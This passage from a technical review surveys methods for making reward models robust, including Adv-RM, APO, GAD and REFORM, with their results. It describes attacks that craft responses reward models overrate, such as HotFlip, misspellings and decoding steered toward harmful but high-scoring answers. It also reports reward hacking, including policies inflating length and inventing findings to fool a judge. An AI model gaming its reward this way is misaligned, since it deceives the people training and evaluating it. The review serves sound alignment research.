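Each response in the dataset appears as a winner for its own prompt and as a loser or a tie for others. Its length, formatting and stock phrases don't change, so they predict the label much less well. The reward model has to account for whether the response fits the prompt.

The labels assume that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt and therefore better than an answer to a different prompt. This will nearly always be true. But most of the new pairs are too easy to teach the reward model anything, so Liu and colleagues ran their existing reward model on a random half of them and kept only pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these increased the training set from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million.

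They also planted a bias to see whether the method would remove it. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. Then they had reward models pick the best of 8 or 64 responses, some of which began with the same phrase. RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

The policies improved too. Liu and colleagues trained them with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a policy directly on preference pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares responses with GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate rose from 33.46% to 52.49%, while the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

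RRM and Adv-RM seem to correct different errors. RRM targets biases that reward models share, such as a preference for length, which Adv-RM's attacker has little incentive to exploit. But RRM doesn't search for the odd responses that a particular reward model scores highly. Bukharin and colleagues call the two methods complementary but tested them only separately.

### Accuracy on ordinary pairs

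A reward model might learn to reject strange responses and get worse at judging normal ones. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. *RewardBench* (2024) divides them into four categories. Chat tests whether a reward model can recognise a thorough and correct answer, and Chat-Hard uses trick questions and subtly different instructions. Safety covers refusals of dangerous requests and mistaken refusals of harmless ones, while Reasoning covers code and mathematics. The overall score is the mean of the four category scores, in per cent:

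| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.29 | 97.21 | 61.18 | 85.41 | 89.38 |
| Adv-RM | 83.99 | 96.09 | 64.04 | 85.14 | 90.70 |

These differences are small when counted in pairs. Based on the category sizes in *RM-R1* (2025), Adv-RM ranked 4 fewer of the 358 Chat pairs correctly, 2 fewer of the 740 Safety pairs, and 13 more of the 456 Chat-Hard pairs, and chance could account for all three differences. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, so both rows show the best of several scores and the benchmark is not an independent test.

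The size of the reward model matters far more here. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2-Preference with the ordinary loss, and it scored 91.5 overall and 80.3 on Chat-Hard. RRM also made a larger difference in its own experiments, though these used another base model and far more data. Liu and colleagues report that it raised the overall score from 80.61 to 84.15. Chat-Hard rose by 14 points, while Reasoning fell by 4 and Chat by a little over 1.

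The adversarial pairs did not visibly reduce ordinary accuracy, and they barely improved it. This is consistent with the steadier RLHF runs, because RewardBench consists mostly of responses that a language model or a person might normally write. Eisenstein and colleagues had already shown, with 25 reward models, that models with nearly equal accuracy on such pairs can still differ greatly elsewhere.

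### Why more attacks did not help

In the synthetic setting, Bukharin and colleagues varied the number of adversarial pairs. About 1,000 gave the best final policy, and adding more made it worse. They suspect overfitting, because the attacks are not very diverse. Reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker repeat a trick that works, such as leaving out punctuation, rather than find new ones. A reward model can probably learn most of what it can from one trick in a few hundred examples, after which more examples mainly dilute the human comparisons. With 5,000 attacks, the attacks would make up 42% of the training data.

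Another possible cause is that the SFT model wrote every chosen response in the adversarial pairs and the attacker wrote every rejected one. A reward model could learn to tell the two apart by style, and so give lower scores to good responses that share the attacker's style. This shortcut would do more to reduce the training loss as the number of adversarial pairs grows. RRM is less exposed to the problem because its rejected responses are as varied as the dataset itself. Bukharin and colleagues tried adding two, three and five times as many RRM pairs as there were original pairs.

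The experiments did not include the simplest comparison, adding 1,000 more human-labelled pairs. If the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues measured also held here, those pairs would raise the best achievable gold score by less than 1%. The attacks didn't raise it much either, but they affected how quickly the policy got worse after its peak, which that growth curve doesn't describe.

With human labels, two rounds of Adv-RM led to the best policy, and later rounds added almost nothing. This is to be expected once the attack fails, because few new responses pass the filter and the next reward model trains on nearly the same data as the last.

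### What a failed attack shows

With DeepSeek-R1 as judge, the attack's success rate fell over successive rounds until Bukharin and colleagues considered the attack no longer successful. The attacker was trained against each new reward model, so the reward model's improvement did not come only from memorising old attacks.

Still, the attack can fail even if the reward model is inaccurate. Adv-RM chooses rejected responses that the second reward model scores very low. Training on them makes the target model agree with the second model more often, and the attacker can't find adversarial responses where the two agree, even if both are wrong. Suppose both give padded, repetitive answers a score of 1.0. With $\lambda = 10$, such an answer earns the attacker 1 − 10 × 1 = −9, so it learns to write something else. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

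The retrained reward models might also be vulnerable to other kinds of attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) points out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test them against standard attacks. Tamber and colleagues did not test Adv-RM themselves, but they trained reward models with 3 billion parameters against several kinds of attack and measured whether the protection carried over to other kinds. Their attacks edit a rejected response step by step until it outscores the chosen one.

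The protection carried over unevenly. Three of these attacks change the text by making random typing errors and word changes, by using the reward model's gradients to choose replacement tokens (HotFlip), or by using a language model to suggest plausible replacement words. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

| Training | Typing errors and word changes | HotFlip | Suggested words |
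|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Against typing errors and word changes | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Against HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 |
| Against inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 |

Training against HotFlip helped against typing errors almost as much as training on typing errors did, but almost no training reduced the success of the suggested-words attack. HotFlip training did slow that attack, raising the average number of edits from 49 to 76.

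These success rates are high because the attacker had many attempts. It could make up to 512 rounds of edits and score 256 candidates in each round. Tamber and colleagues found that the same reward models looked misleadingly robust when the attacker had fewer attempts. Adv-RM submits the best of only four responses per prompt, so a low success rate might partly reflect too few attempts.

The RLHF runs are better evidence of whether Adv-RM is useful for RLHF than the failed attacks are, because the policy in those runs is trained to get high scores of any kind, including ones on which the two reward models agree. The attacks edit a bad response hundreds of times to find wording that happens to score well. This is not much like what a policy does in training, so Adv-RM could still be useful for RLHF even if it failed these tests.

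### Cost, code and data

Two rounds of Adv-RM take about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. Training an 8B reward model takes 4 hours on 8 NVIDIA A100 processors, or 32 A100-hours. Training a policy or an attacker takes 12 hours on 16 of them, or 192. Bukharin and colleagues give totals of 224 A100-hours for ordinary RLHF and 672 for Adv-RM, and the stages add up as follows:

| Stage | Ordinary RLHF | Adv-RM, two rounds |
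|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 32 | 32 |
| Round 1: attacker and new reward model | – | 192 + 32 |
| Round 2: attacker and new reward model | – | 192 + 32 |
| Policy | 192 | 192 |
| Total | 224 | 672 |

This sum excludes the second reward model that the attacker needs, which would take another 32 A100-hours if a developer had to train one. It also excludes a last attack to confirm that the final reward model resists it, which would take 192 A100-hours. With both, the total is 896 A100-hours, four times the compute for ordinary RLHF. However, a developer runs the attackers only once per reward model and can then train any number of policies against it. Trying several values of $\lambda$, as Bukharin and colleagues did, adds a full attacker run for each value.

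Bukharin and colleagues promised to release all code and data, but as of July 2025 the paper's listing linked to neither, and they had not revised the paper since 11 April. Bukharin (2025) also covers the work in the last chapter of a Georgia Tech dissertation, *Robust and Flexible Reward Modeling for LLM Alignment*. The experiments ran on NeMo-Aligner, which NVIDIA stopped actively maintaining in May 2025 in favour of a newer toolkit, NeMo RL.

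## Adversarial Preference Optimization: using the policy's own answers as the bad examples

Adv-RM trains a separate attacker for each reward model it repairs. An earlier method, Adversarial Preference Optimization (APO), uses the policy's own responses as the bad examples. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) first released their paper of the same name in November 2023. They designed APO to keep the reward model accurate as the policy's responses drift away from the ones people had compared. Developers usually deal with this drift by periodically paying people to compare new responses. APO instead pairs each new response with a "golden" answer, a high-quality reference answer to the same prompt, and labels the golden answer as better.

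### The game and its two constraints

The reward model $r$ and the policy $\pi$ pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)<\eta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,Q_r\big)<\eta_2$$

The policy is trained to raise its average score, while the reward model is trained to score the policy's responses as far below the golden answers as possible. The first constraint is the usual limit on how far the policy may move from the SFT model. The second limits how far $Q_r$ may differ from $P$, where $P$ is the true probability that a person prefers one response to another and $Q_r$ is the probability that the reward model predicts from the gap between its scores. This keeps the reward model from widening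 the gap between the golden answers and the policy's responses in ways that contradict human preferences too much.

Training alternates between the policy and the reward model, updating one for an epoch (a full pass through its data) while the other stays fixed. When the policy is updated, the golden answers' average score is constant and drops out of the objective, leaving ordinary RLHF. Any method of training a policy with a reward model works for this step.

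Cheng and colleagues make two changes that turn the reward model's problem into a familiar one. A reward model could widen the average gap forever by scaling up all its scores, so they first replace that average with the Bradley-Terry loss, which levels off as the gap grows. Once a golden answer is 5 points ahead, this loss pushes the gap wider less than 1% as strongly as the plain average would.

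The second change turns the constraint into a penalty with weight $\beta_2$. The KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_r) = -H(P) - \mathbb{E}_P\big[\log Q_r\big]$$

The entropy $H(P)$ depends only on people's preferences, so training can't change it. The other part is the Bradley-Terry loss on human comparisons. The reward model's loss is therefore the same formula applied to two datasets:

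$$L = L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\text{golden answer over policy's response}) + \beta_2\, L_{\mathrm{BT}}(\text{human preference pairs})$$

In each round, the current policy answers the prompts that have golden answers. A reward model trains on pairs of golden and policy answers, along with the human preference pairs. The policy then writes several responses to each prompt in a different set, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the scored responses.

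APO's objective closely resembles that of a Wasserstein GAN, a generative adversarial network whose discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability. Like APO's reward model, that discriminator maximises the gap between the average scores of real and generated samples, but a Lipschitz condition limits how quickly its score can change from one input to another. Under this limit, the largest possible gap measures the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. APO's reward model has no such limit, so its gap is not strictly a Wasserstein distance, as Cheng and colleagues note.

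APO also resembles generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. In that method, a discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from a learner's, and the learner is rewarded for actions that pass as the expert's. APO uses golden answers in place of the expert's actions. It differs mainly in that it ties the reward model to human preferences, while imitation learning puts no constraint on the discriminator.

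### When the golden answer is not the better one

The policy in APO tries to write responses that score well rather than searching for bad ones, and many of them will be good. APO still treats every response as worse than the golden answer, much as a GAN treats every generated image as a fake.

The advantage of using the policy's own responses is that the reward model trains on the kind of text it will score next. But this is a weak way to find serious errors. When Bukharin and colleagues tried an over-optimized policy as an attacker, fewer than 3% of its responses met their strict criterion for a successful attack.

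How often the golden answer is better depends on its source. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4 for the golden answers and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, for the responses. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. GPT-4 explains how to blot the stain and what to put on it, while Alpaca only suggests buying a stain remover. If the reward model scores these answers 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.51, and training correctly widens the gap between the scores.

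Now suppose a user describes a violent film scene and asks who directed the film. OpenAI's content filter blocks the request, so the golden answer is a stock refusal, while Alpaca names the right director. If the refusal scores 0.1 and Alpaca's answer 1.3, the loss is 1.46. This pair changes the reward model almost twice as much as the first, and in the wrong direction.

The examples are invented, but the golden answers do include stock refusals. The filter blocked about 5,000 of some 20,000 requests, and for those Cheng and colleagues used refusals picked at random from a few they had written. Refusing was often right, since many of the dataset's prompts are deliberately harmful. But about a quarter of the golden answers use nearly the same wording, so a reward model could learn to score that wording highly wherever it appears. For another 1,700 prompts, GPT-4 gave no usable reply, and the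 golden answer was the better of the dataset's own two responses.

Wrong labels also become more common as the policy improves. If its responses were as good as the golden answers on average, about half the labels would be wrong. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what a reward model learns if it trains only on pairs of this kind. The score that minimises the loss is

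$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y|x)}{q(y|x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that the author of the reference answers would write $y$, $q$ is the probability of $y$ among the rejected responses, and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt.

This formula measures how typical a response is of the reference author compared with the policy, which is a good guide to quality only while the reference author is clearly better. Suppose the reference author gives a short answer to a question 2% of the time and a long one 98% of the time, while the policy gives the short one 20% of the time. The short answer scores $\log(0.02/0.20) = -2.3$ and the long one $\log(0.98/0.80) = 0.2$, even if both are correct and the user would prefer the short one. In APO, the loss on human comparisons pulls the reward model back toward quality.

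### What happened to the reward model

Cheng and colleagues used the Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which people compared two responses to each of about 86,000 prompts. They set aside 20,000 prompts, with their human comparisons, for training reward models. The other 66,000 served as prompts for the policy. All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on the human comparisons in the test set, which has 4,700 prompts:

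| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 human comparisons only | 63.04 | 0.019 |
| APO, round 1, responses from Alpaca | 66.73 | 0.033 |
| APO, round 1, responses from Alpaca2 | 67.05 | 0.037 |
| APO, round 2 | 67.07 | 0.025 |
| APO, round 3 | 67.56 | 0.031 |
| All 86,000 human comparisons | 72.34 | 0.010 |

Alpaca2 is a version of Alpaca built on the newer LLaMA 2. Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies, so the round 3 reward model was off by about 3 percentage points on average. Calibration probably got worse because GPT-4's answers are usually much better than a 7B model's. Training on such easy pairs encourages confident predictions, even though people's preferences between two ordinary responses are often close.

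Three rounds of APO gained 4.5 points, about half of what 66,000 more human comparisons would have added. But 3.7 of those points came in the first round, when the rejected responses came from Alpaca. It hadn't yet been trained against these reward models, so its responses couldn't contain tricks for exploiting them. Most of the gain must therefore have come from learning how GPT-4's answers differ from a weaker model's. Training the policy and reward model against each other added less than a point. That smaller gain may be real, because accuracy on a separate validation set rose by a similar amount, from 65.97% to 66.74%.

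Cheng and colleagues also removed or changed parts of the method in the first round:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 66.73 | 0.033 |
| Starting from the previous reward model | 64.17 | 0.057 |
| Plain average gap instead of Bradley-Terry | 63.94 | 0.067 |
| More training on human comparisons, no golden pairs | 63.53 | 0.041 |
| Golden pairs only, no human comparisons | 56.58 | 0.167 |

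The last row shows how much the second constraint matters. A reward model trained only to tell GPT-4's answers from Alpaca's predicted human preferences little better than chance, and Cheng and colleagues judged it too poor to train a policy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a policy and reward model trained together can settle on shared shortcuts if there is no outside preference data to guide them.

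### What happened to the policy

Policies were trained with the ordinary reward model and with APO's, using three methods for each: rejection sampling, RRHF and direct preference optimization (DPO). Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the best-scoring of four responses, and RRHF also teaches it to rank the four by score. GPT-4 then compared the trained policies' responses with those of Alpaca2, their starting point. Some of these comparisons were ties.

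| Method | Ordinary: wins (%) | Ordinary: losses (%) | APO: wins (%) | APO: losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 35.78 | 20.89 | 36.43 | 21.40 |
| RRHF | 62.77 | 10.22 | 69.64 | 9.53 |
| DPO | 68.86 | 14.90 | 74.22 | 14.87 |

With DPO, APO turned about 5% of the comparisons from ties into wins and left the number of losses unchanged. With rejection sampling, it made almost no difference after one round. Rejection sampling was the only method Cheng and colleagues ran for three rounds, and APO's advantage grew with each round.

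GPT-4 is a questionable judge here because APO trained the reward model to prefer GPT-4's own answers. A policy could win more comparisons by sounding more like GPT-4 without being more useful to people. Human annotators also favoured the APO versions, but they compared responses to only 100 prompts.

These experiments provide little evidence about reward hacking. Cheng and colleagues found PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, too slow for their hardware. The three methods they used instead train on a fixed batch of responses in each round, which gives the policy fewer chances to find and exploit the reward model's errors. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also didn't train a policy until its true quality started to fall, so it isn't known whether APO would delay that point.

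### Is it free of extra annotation?

According to the abstract, the reward model adapts "without any additional annotation". This is true of the later rounds, which reuse the same golden answers with new responses from the policy. But someone has to write those answers first, and Cheng and colleagues say that writing one takes much more work than comparing two responses. They avoided this work by using GPT-4. APO's reward model had the same 20,000 human comparisons as the ordinary one, plus about 20,000 golden answers, mostly from this much stronger model.

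A developer with that many GPT-4 answers could simply fine-tune the policy on them. Cheng and colleagues tried this as a control and scored the results with a reward model trained on all the human comparisons and two further datasets:

| Starting from Alpaca | Ordinary reward model | APO |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| RRHF | 1.72 | 1.99 |
| DPO | 2.35 | 2.61 |
| Fine-tuning on the golden answers | 2.18 | – |

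The paper concludes that the golden answers are more useful in APO than in fine-tuning. The table supports this only for DPO, which beats fine-tuning even with the ordinary reward model, so its lead can't be credited to APO alone. The other two methods with APO score below fine-tuning. The order is the same when training starts from Alpaca2, although RRHF with APO nearly matches fine-tuning (2.30 against 2.31) and beats it under a second scoring model.

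The golden answers can be used in both ways. The most informative test would have been to fine-tune on them first and then run DPO, once with each reward model. That would have shown whether APO gains anything from the answers that fine-tuning doesn't.

### Later work: training both models at every step

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) ran a version of that test in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), aims to make a small model imitate a larger one whose developer provides only its text. They used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts as the references and first fine-tuned the policy on them for one epoch. GAD then trains the policy and reward model in nearly the same adversarial game as APO, but it updates the reward model at every training step and uses no human comparisons.

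With GPT-4o as judge, a 14-billion-parameter policy scored 52.1 after GAD and 50.6 after fine-tuning alone for the same number of epochs, so joint training added 1.5 points. Ma and colleagues later repeated the comparison with two smaller policies and three other judges, and GAD's average lead over fine-tuning ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points.

Ye and colleagues also provide the direct evidence on reward hacking that the APO experiments lack. They trained one policy against a reward model that had been trained on the policy's earlier responses and then frozen. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged about 330. No comparable increase occurred at any point in the run when the reward model kept learning. A milder form of the problem may have remained, though. The 14B policy's average response grew from 322 to 439 tokens, well past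 the length it was supposed to imitate, and Ye and colleagues considered length when choosing which checkpoint to report.

That policy also scored slightly higher than GPT-5-Chat on all four test sets. If GPT-4o's scores are right, many of the labels had become wrong by then, because GAD still marked every GPT-5-Chat answer as better. Ma and colleagues raised GAD's average scores by another 1 to 2 points by drawing half of each reward-model batch from comparisons made in recent steps. They wanted to stop the reward model from forgetting faults that the policy had temporarily stopped showing. Older responses are more likely to be worse than the reference, so the change may also have made the labels more accurate.

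*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) relaxes the assumption that the policy's answer is always the worse one. The model that compares the two answers can call a tie and receive part of the reward. On mathematics problems, a small policy reached 41.3% accuracy with ties and 38.6% without. The comparing model still gets no reward for preferring the policy's answer, however good it is.

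The assumption does the least harm when no answer can be better than the reference. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, trained a judge to estimate the probability that an answer came from the reference set, and used that probability as the policy's only reward. One task was multiplying four-digit numbers. Each problem has only one right answer, so a correct response is identical to the reference and gives the judge no basis for a lower score.

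The policy reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% after a shorter training run in which a program checked the answers. Fine-tuning on the same references reached only 0.5%, presumably because they contained the products without any working. Fine-tuning did better than the judge at deriving a molecule's chemical formula from a text description of its structure, with 94.5% accuracy compared with 81.6%.

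A larger judge helped in these tasks. With the smallest judge, the policy reached only 86.1% on multiplication. Ye and colleagues, however, had found that a reward model larger than the policy made results slightly worse, because the two were no longer evenly matched. Bou and colleagues skip the judge's updates when it becomes too accurate, which may explain why they could use larger judges.

They also applied the method to writing, where no program can check the answer. The policy had to write the abstract of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real abstract next to a generated one mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. The arguments in the later abstracts were more coherent, moving from preliminary findings to hypotheses and experiments. But the policy had no findings, so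 it made them up, and the judge rewarded it for abstracts that looked real.

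## REFORM and ARES: finding misjudged responses by steering or prompting a model

Adv-RM uses 192 A100-hours to train each attacker, and APO depends on the faults the policy happens to show. REFORM and ARES look for misjudged responses without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. REFORM uses the target reward model's scores to steer a language model token by token. ARES prompts a model to write a harmful and a safe response to the same request, then checks how the reward model scores them. REFORM also searches for the opposite error, good responses that score too low, which neither Adv-RM nor APO looks for.

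### How REFORM steers a model

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) adapts controlled decoding, which developers normally use to improve a model's answers without retraining the model. At each step, the language model proposes several next tokens, the reward model scores the text that each would produce, and the decoder favours the higher-scoring tokens. REFORM, first released in July 2025, applies the same procedure to a model that writes bad answers.

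Pathmanathan and Huang train a language model to give bad answers by swapping the labels in the preference data, so that every rejected response becomes the chosen one. At each step, the model's five most likely tokens should all continue a bad answer, and the decoder picks the one that the reward model scores highest. The finished response should therefore be bad but still score well.

Write $y_{<i}$ for the text so far, $v$ for a candidate token, and $\pi^-$ for the model trained on flipped preferences. The rule for choosing the next token is

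$$\arg\max_{v \,\in\, \text{top } 5} \; r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \,|\, x, y_{<i})$$

The second term keeps the text readable by favouring likely tokens, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

Suppose a student asks how to cheat in an exam, and the model has written "The easiest way is to". This invented example uses three candidates instead of five:

| Next word | Probability | Reward score | Total with $\alpha = 1$ | Total with $\alpha = 2$ |
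|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 0.60 | −1.0 | −1.51 | −2.02 |
| hide | 0.30 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −2.21 |
| discreetly | 0.10 | 1.5 | −0.80 | −3.11 |

With $\alpha = 1$ the rule picks "discreetly", the least likely word, because its higher score outweighs its low probability. With $\alpha = 2$ it picks "copy", as the unsteered model usually would. The decoder then adds the chosen word to the text and repeats the step.

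Here the reward model has to score unfinished responses, although it was trained on finished ones. Estimating each continuation's final score would be more accurate but much slower. Pathmanathan and Huang rely on experiments by Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, who found that scoring the unfinished text works well enough. Even with this shortcut, a 512-token response takes 2,560 reward-model evaluations. The procedure needs only scores and token probabilities, so it also works on a reward model whose weights are secret.

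For underrated responses, everything is reversed. A model trained on the original preferences, $\pi^+$, proposes tokens that should continue a good answer, and the decoder looks for the one with the lowest score:

$$\arg\min_{v \,\in\, \text{top } 5} \; r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) - \alpha \log \pi^+(v \,|\, x, y_{<i})$$

The minus sign is correct, even though it appears to penalize likely tokens. The rule picks the smallest total, and the logarithm of a probability is negative, so subtracting it adds more to the total for a less likely token. For example, if two tokens both leave the score at 1.0 and have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.1, their totals with $\alpha = 1$ are 1.36 and 3.30, and the rule picks the likelier token. With a plus sign, it would pick the rarer one. The published code agrees with the minus sign, since it reverses the sign of the reward and adds the likelihood term in both searches.

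Unlike both formulas, the code samples the next token instead of always taking the best one. It converts the candidates' scores into probabilities, adds them to the language model's probabilities with equal weight, and converts the sums into probabilities again. If these conversions are ordinary softmax functions at the listed temperature of 0.6, the code picks "discreetly" only a little more than half the time.

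With five candidates, no token can then have a probability above about 88%, even if the language model is certain of it and the reward model strongly favours it. At least one token in eight would be a lower-ranked candidate, which usually causes a spelling mistake when it falls halfway through a long word. The published responses contain many such mistakes, including "phishig" in a response that Pathmanathan and Huang classify as exploiting misspellings. Some of the misspellings may therefore come from the sampling and have little to do with the reward model.

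### What the search finds

Some of the errors are serious. In one example, a user asks how to make a partner feel inferior so that the partner gives up their opinions. The steered response recommends humiliation and even physical abuse, and a 14-billion-parameter reward model gave it 4.16. The dataset's two responses, which advise against the idea, scored 0.50 and 0.03.

The search for underrated responses also found a clear error. When a user asks how to attack a bank's computers for profit, the steered response refuses, with erratic spelling and capitals, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored it −1.21. The dataset's two responses, which both explain how to carry out the attack, scored 3.28 and 2.08.

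In other cases it is hard to call the low score a mistake. One user asks in English how to get a bank loan by fraud. The steered response, in Chinese, describes the usual application process, mentions that fraud is illegal, and then breaks down into repetitions of the word for "ring". The reward model gave it −3.15, which is too low only compared with the 2.94 it gave to instructions for the fraud. REFORM treats this response as a good one, so training on it would teach the reward model to score broken text above harmful advice.

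Pathmanathan and Huang compared their search with two baselines that use a large language model to rewrite existing responses. The first prompts the model to make a random change. The second, attribute-based prompting, gives the model a question and two scored responses, and asks it to make one response better or worse on a named attribute such as clarity, harmlessness or verbosity. For this second method, someone has to guess beforehand which attributes matter to the reward model. Neither baseline uses the reward model's scores to guide the wording as the language model writes.

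They judged the results in three ways. They measured readability by how predictable the text was to GPT-2, an old language model. They used Google's Gemini to rate how harmful each response was, to check that a supposedly good response was still about as harmless as the original and a bad one about as harmful. They also measured the share of prompts for which the reward model wrongly ranked the new response against the other response in its pair.

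REFORM's search clearly beat both baselines at finding underrated responses, since the baselines mostly failed to find any. Its steering had no advantage for overrated responses, which are the ones that lead to reward hacking. Random changes and attribute-based prompting, which simply asks a language model to rewrite an answer, already found such errors, and REFORM found fewer than hoped. Letting the decoder choose among ten or more tokens found more but made the text less readable, so REFORM kept the number at five.

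The third measure also has a high baseline because it counts every misranked pair, including those the reward model misranked before the attack. The 7-billion-parameter reward models misranked 31% to 37% of ordinary test pairs, so an attack that changed nothing would appear to succeed about a third of the time.

### Retraining on the variants

REFORM attacks only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which are the pairs the reward model ranks most confidently. This choice is surprising because such pairs have almost no effect on further training, but Pathmanathan and Huang cite earlier work, led by Pathmanathan, in which low-loss pairs strongly influenced what a reward model learned.

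The choice also sets a high bar for a successful attack. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 0, a variant of the chosen response has to score below 0 to reverse the order, so its score must fall by more than 3 points. The search produces two variants for each selected pair, and each joins a new preference pair:

| Variant | Chosen response in the new pair | Rejected response in the new pair |
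|---|---|---|
| Underrated good response | The variant | The original rejected response |
| Overrated bad response | The original chosen response | The variant |

The reward model then trains from scratch on the old and new pairs together. The experiments used Beavertails, a safety preference dataset from Peking University, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which APO also used. REFORM increased the Anthropic training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and Beavertails from 73,907 to 81,297. RRM, which borrows responses from other prompts, increased the Anthropic set to 340,296 pairs, adding 70 times as many as REFORM.

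These totals don't quite fit the description of the method. Pathmanathan and Huang say that they keep a variant only if it reverses the reward model's ranking. But the dataset grew by 4,253 pairs, which is almost exactly two variants for each of the about 2,127 pairs that make up 5% of the original 42,537. The Beavertails total also grew by almost exactly 10%. Either they repeated the search until every variant passed, or the final datasets included variants that the reward model had ranked correctly. Including those variants would do little harm if their labels are right, but the added pairs would correct fewer errors than their number suggests.

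Accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on the Anthropic data and from 68.75% to 67.01% on Beavertails. Each test used 512 pairs, so the drops amount to three and about nine pairs, and both could be due to chance.

Training from scratch mattered a great deal. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead continued training the finished Beavertails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy fell to 51.51%, barely better than guessing. Adding a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.32%. Like APO's reward model, it needed ordinary human comparisons in its training data to stay accurate.

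### Does the new reward model ignore superficial changes?

To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama-3 70B alter the chosen response in each test pair. It made the response wordier, or it put harmful words in capitals, repeated them or misspelled them. They then measured the percentage drop in the number of pairs the reward model ranked correctly. For example, a fall from 300 correct pairs to 180 is a 40% drop.

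Pathmanathan and Huang report that REFORM improved robustness by an average of 35–45% across both datasets and two reward models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. REFORM also did better on average than RRM. They report a slight decline only for capital letters.

The tests resemble the training data, which favours REFORM. Its variants often contain odd capitals, misspellings and padding, so the reward model had already practised on something similar. The published examples also raise the question of what the reward model learned from them. In this table, "before" is the score of the original chosen response and "after" is the score of the altered version:

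| Change | Ordinary model: before | Ordinary model: after | REFORM: before | REFORM: after | REFORM: rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 4.63 | −15.44 | 3.81 | 4.53 | 2.44 |
| Harmful words in capitals | 1.71 | −0.34 | 2.09 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| Harmful words repeated | 3.28 | −8.38 | 3.39 | 8.75 | 2.84 |

The ordinary reward model's score changes too much. It drops by 20 points for wordiness, even though the two original responses were only about a tenth of a point apart. The REFORM model's score changes much less than the ordinary model's in response to capitals, but it still ranks the pair wrongly.

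The repeated words are more worrying. The original response explains how to attack a bank, and people had preferred it only because the alternative was no better. The altered version repeats words such as "malware" and "panic" throughout. A reward model that ignored the repetition would have kept the score near 3.39, but the REFORM model raised it to 8.75. The test counts this as a success because the altered response still scores above the rejected one.

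One example can't establish a pattern, but the training data could produce one. In half of the new pairs, the chosen response is strangely written and the rejected one is often fluent. A reward model could reduce its loss on those pairs by scoring strange text higher in general. In the other half, the rejected response is strange, which has the opposite effect, so the two may partly cancel out. A fairer test would also have altered the rejected responses, to see whether repetition or misspelling can now make a bad answer outscore a good one.

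Pathmanathan and Huang consider a related objection, that a policy trained on the new reward model might start to produce responses with such flaws if the reward model gives them high scores. They reply that the policy starts from a model that writes clean text, and that the KL penalty keeps it close to that model. The result therefore depends on the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues found worked much like stopping training early.

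### The policies trained with REFORM

Three kinds of experiment used the new reward model to improve a 7-billion-parameter policy: best-of-16 sampling, PPO, and DPO on pairs the reward model labelled. Gemini rated each response from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request).

With all three methods, the responses were as harmless as with the ordinary reward model or slightly more so, and about as readable. Diversity changed little. After PPO, 16 responses to the same prompt varied slightly more in wording and slightly less in meaning. After DPO, responses varied slightly less in both wording and meaning in the experiments with the smaller reward model.

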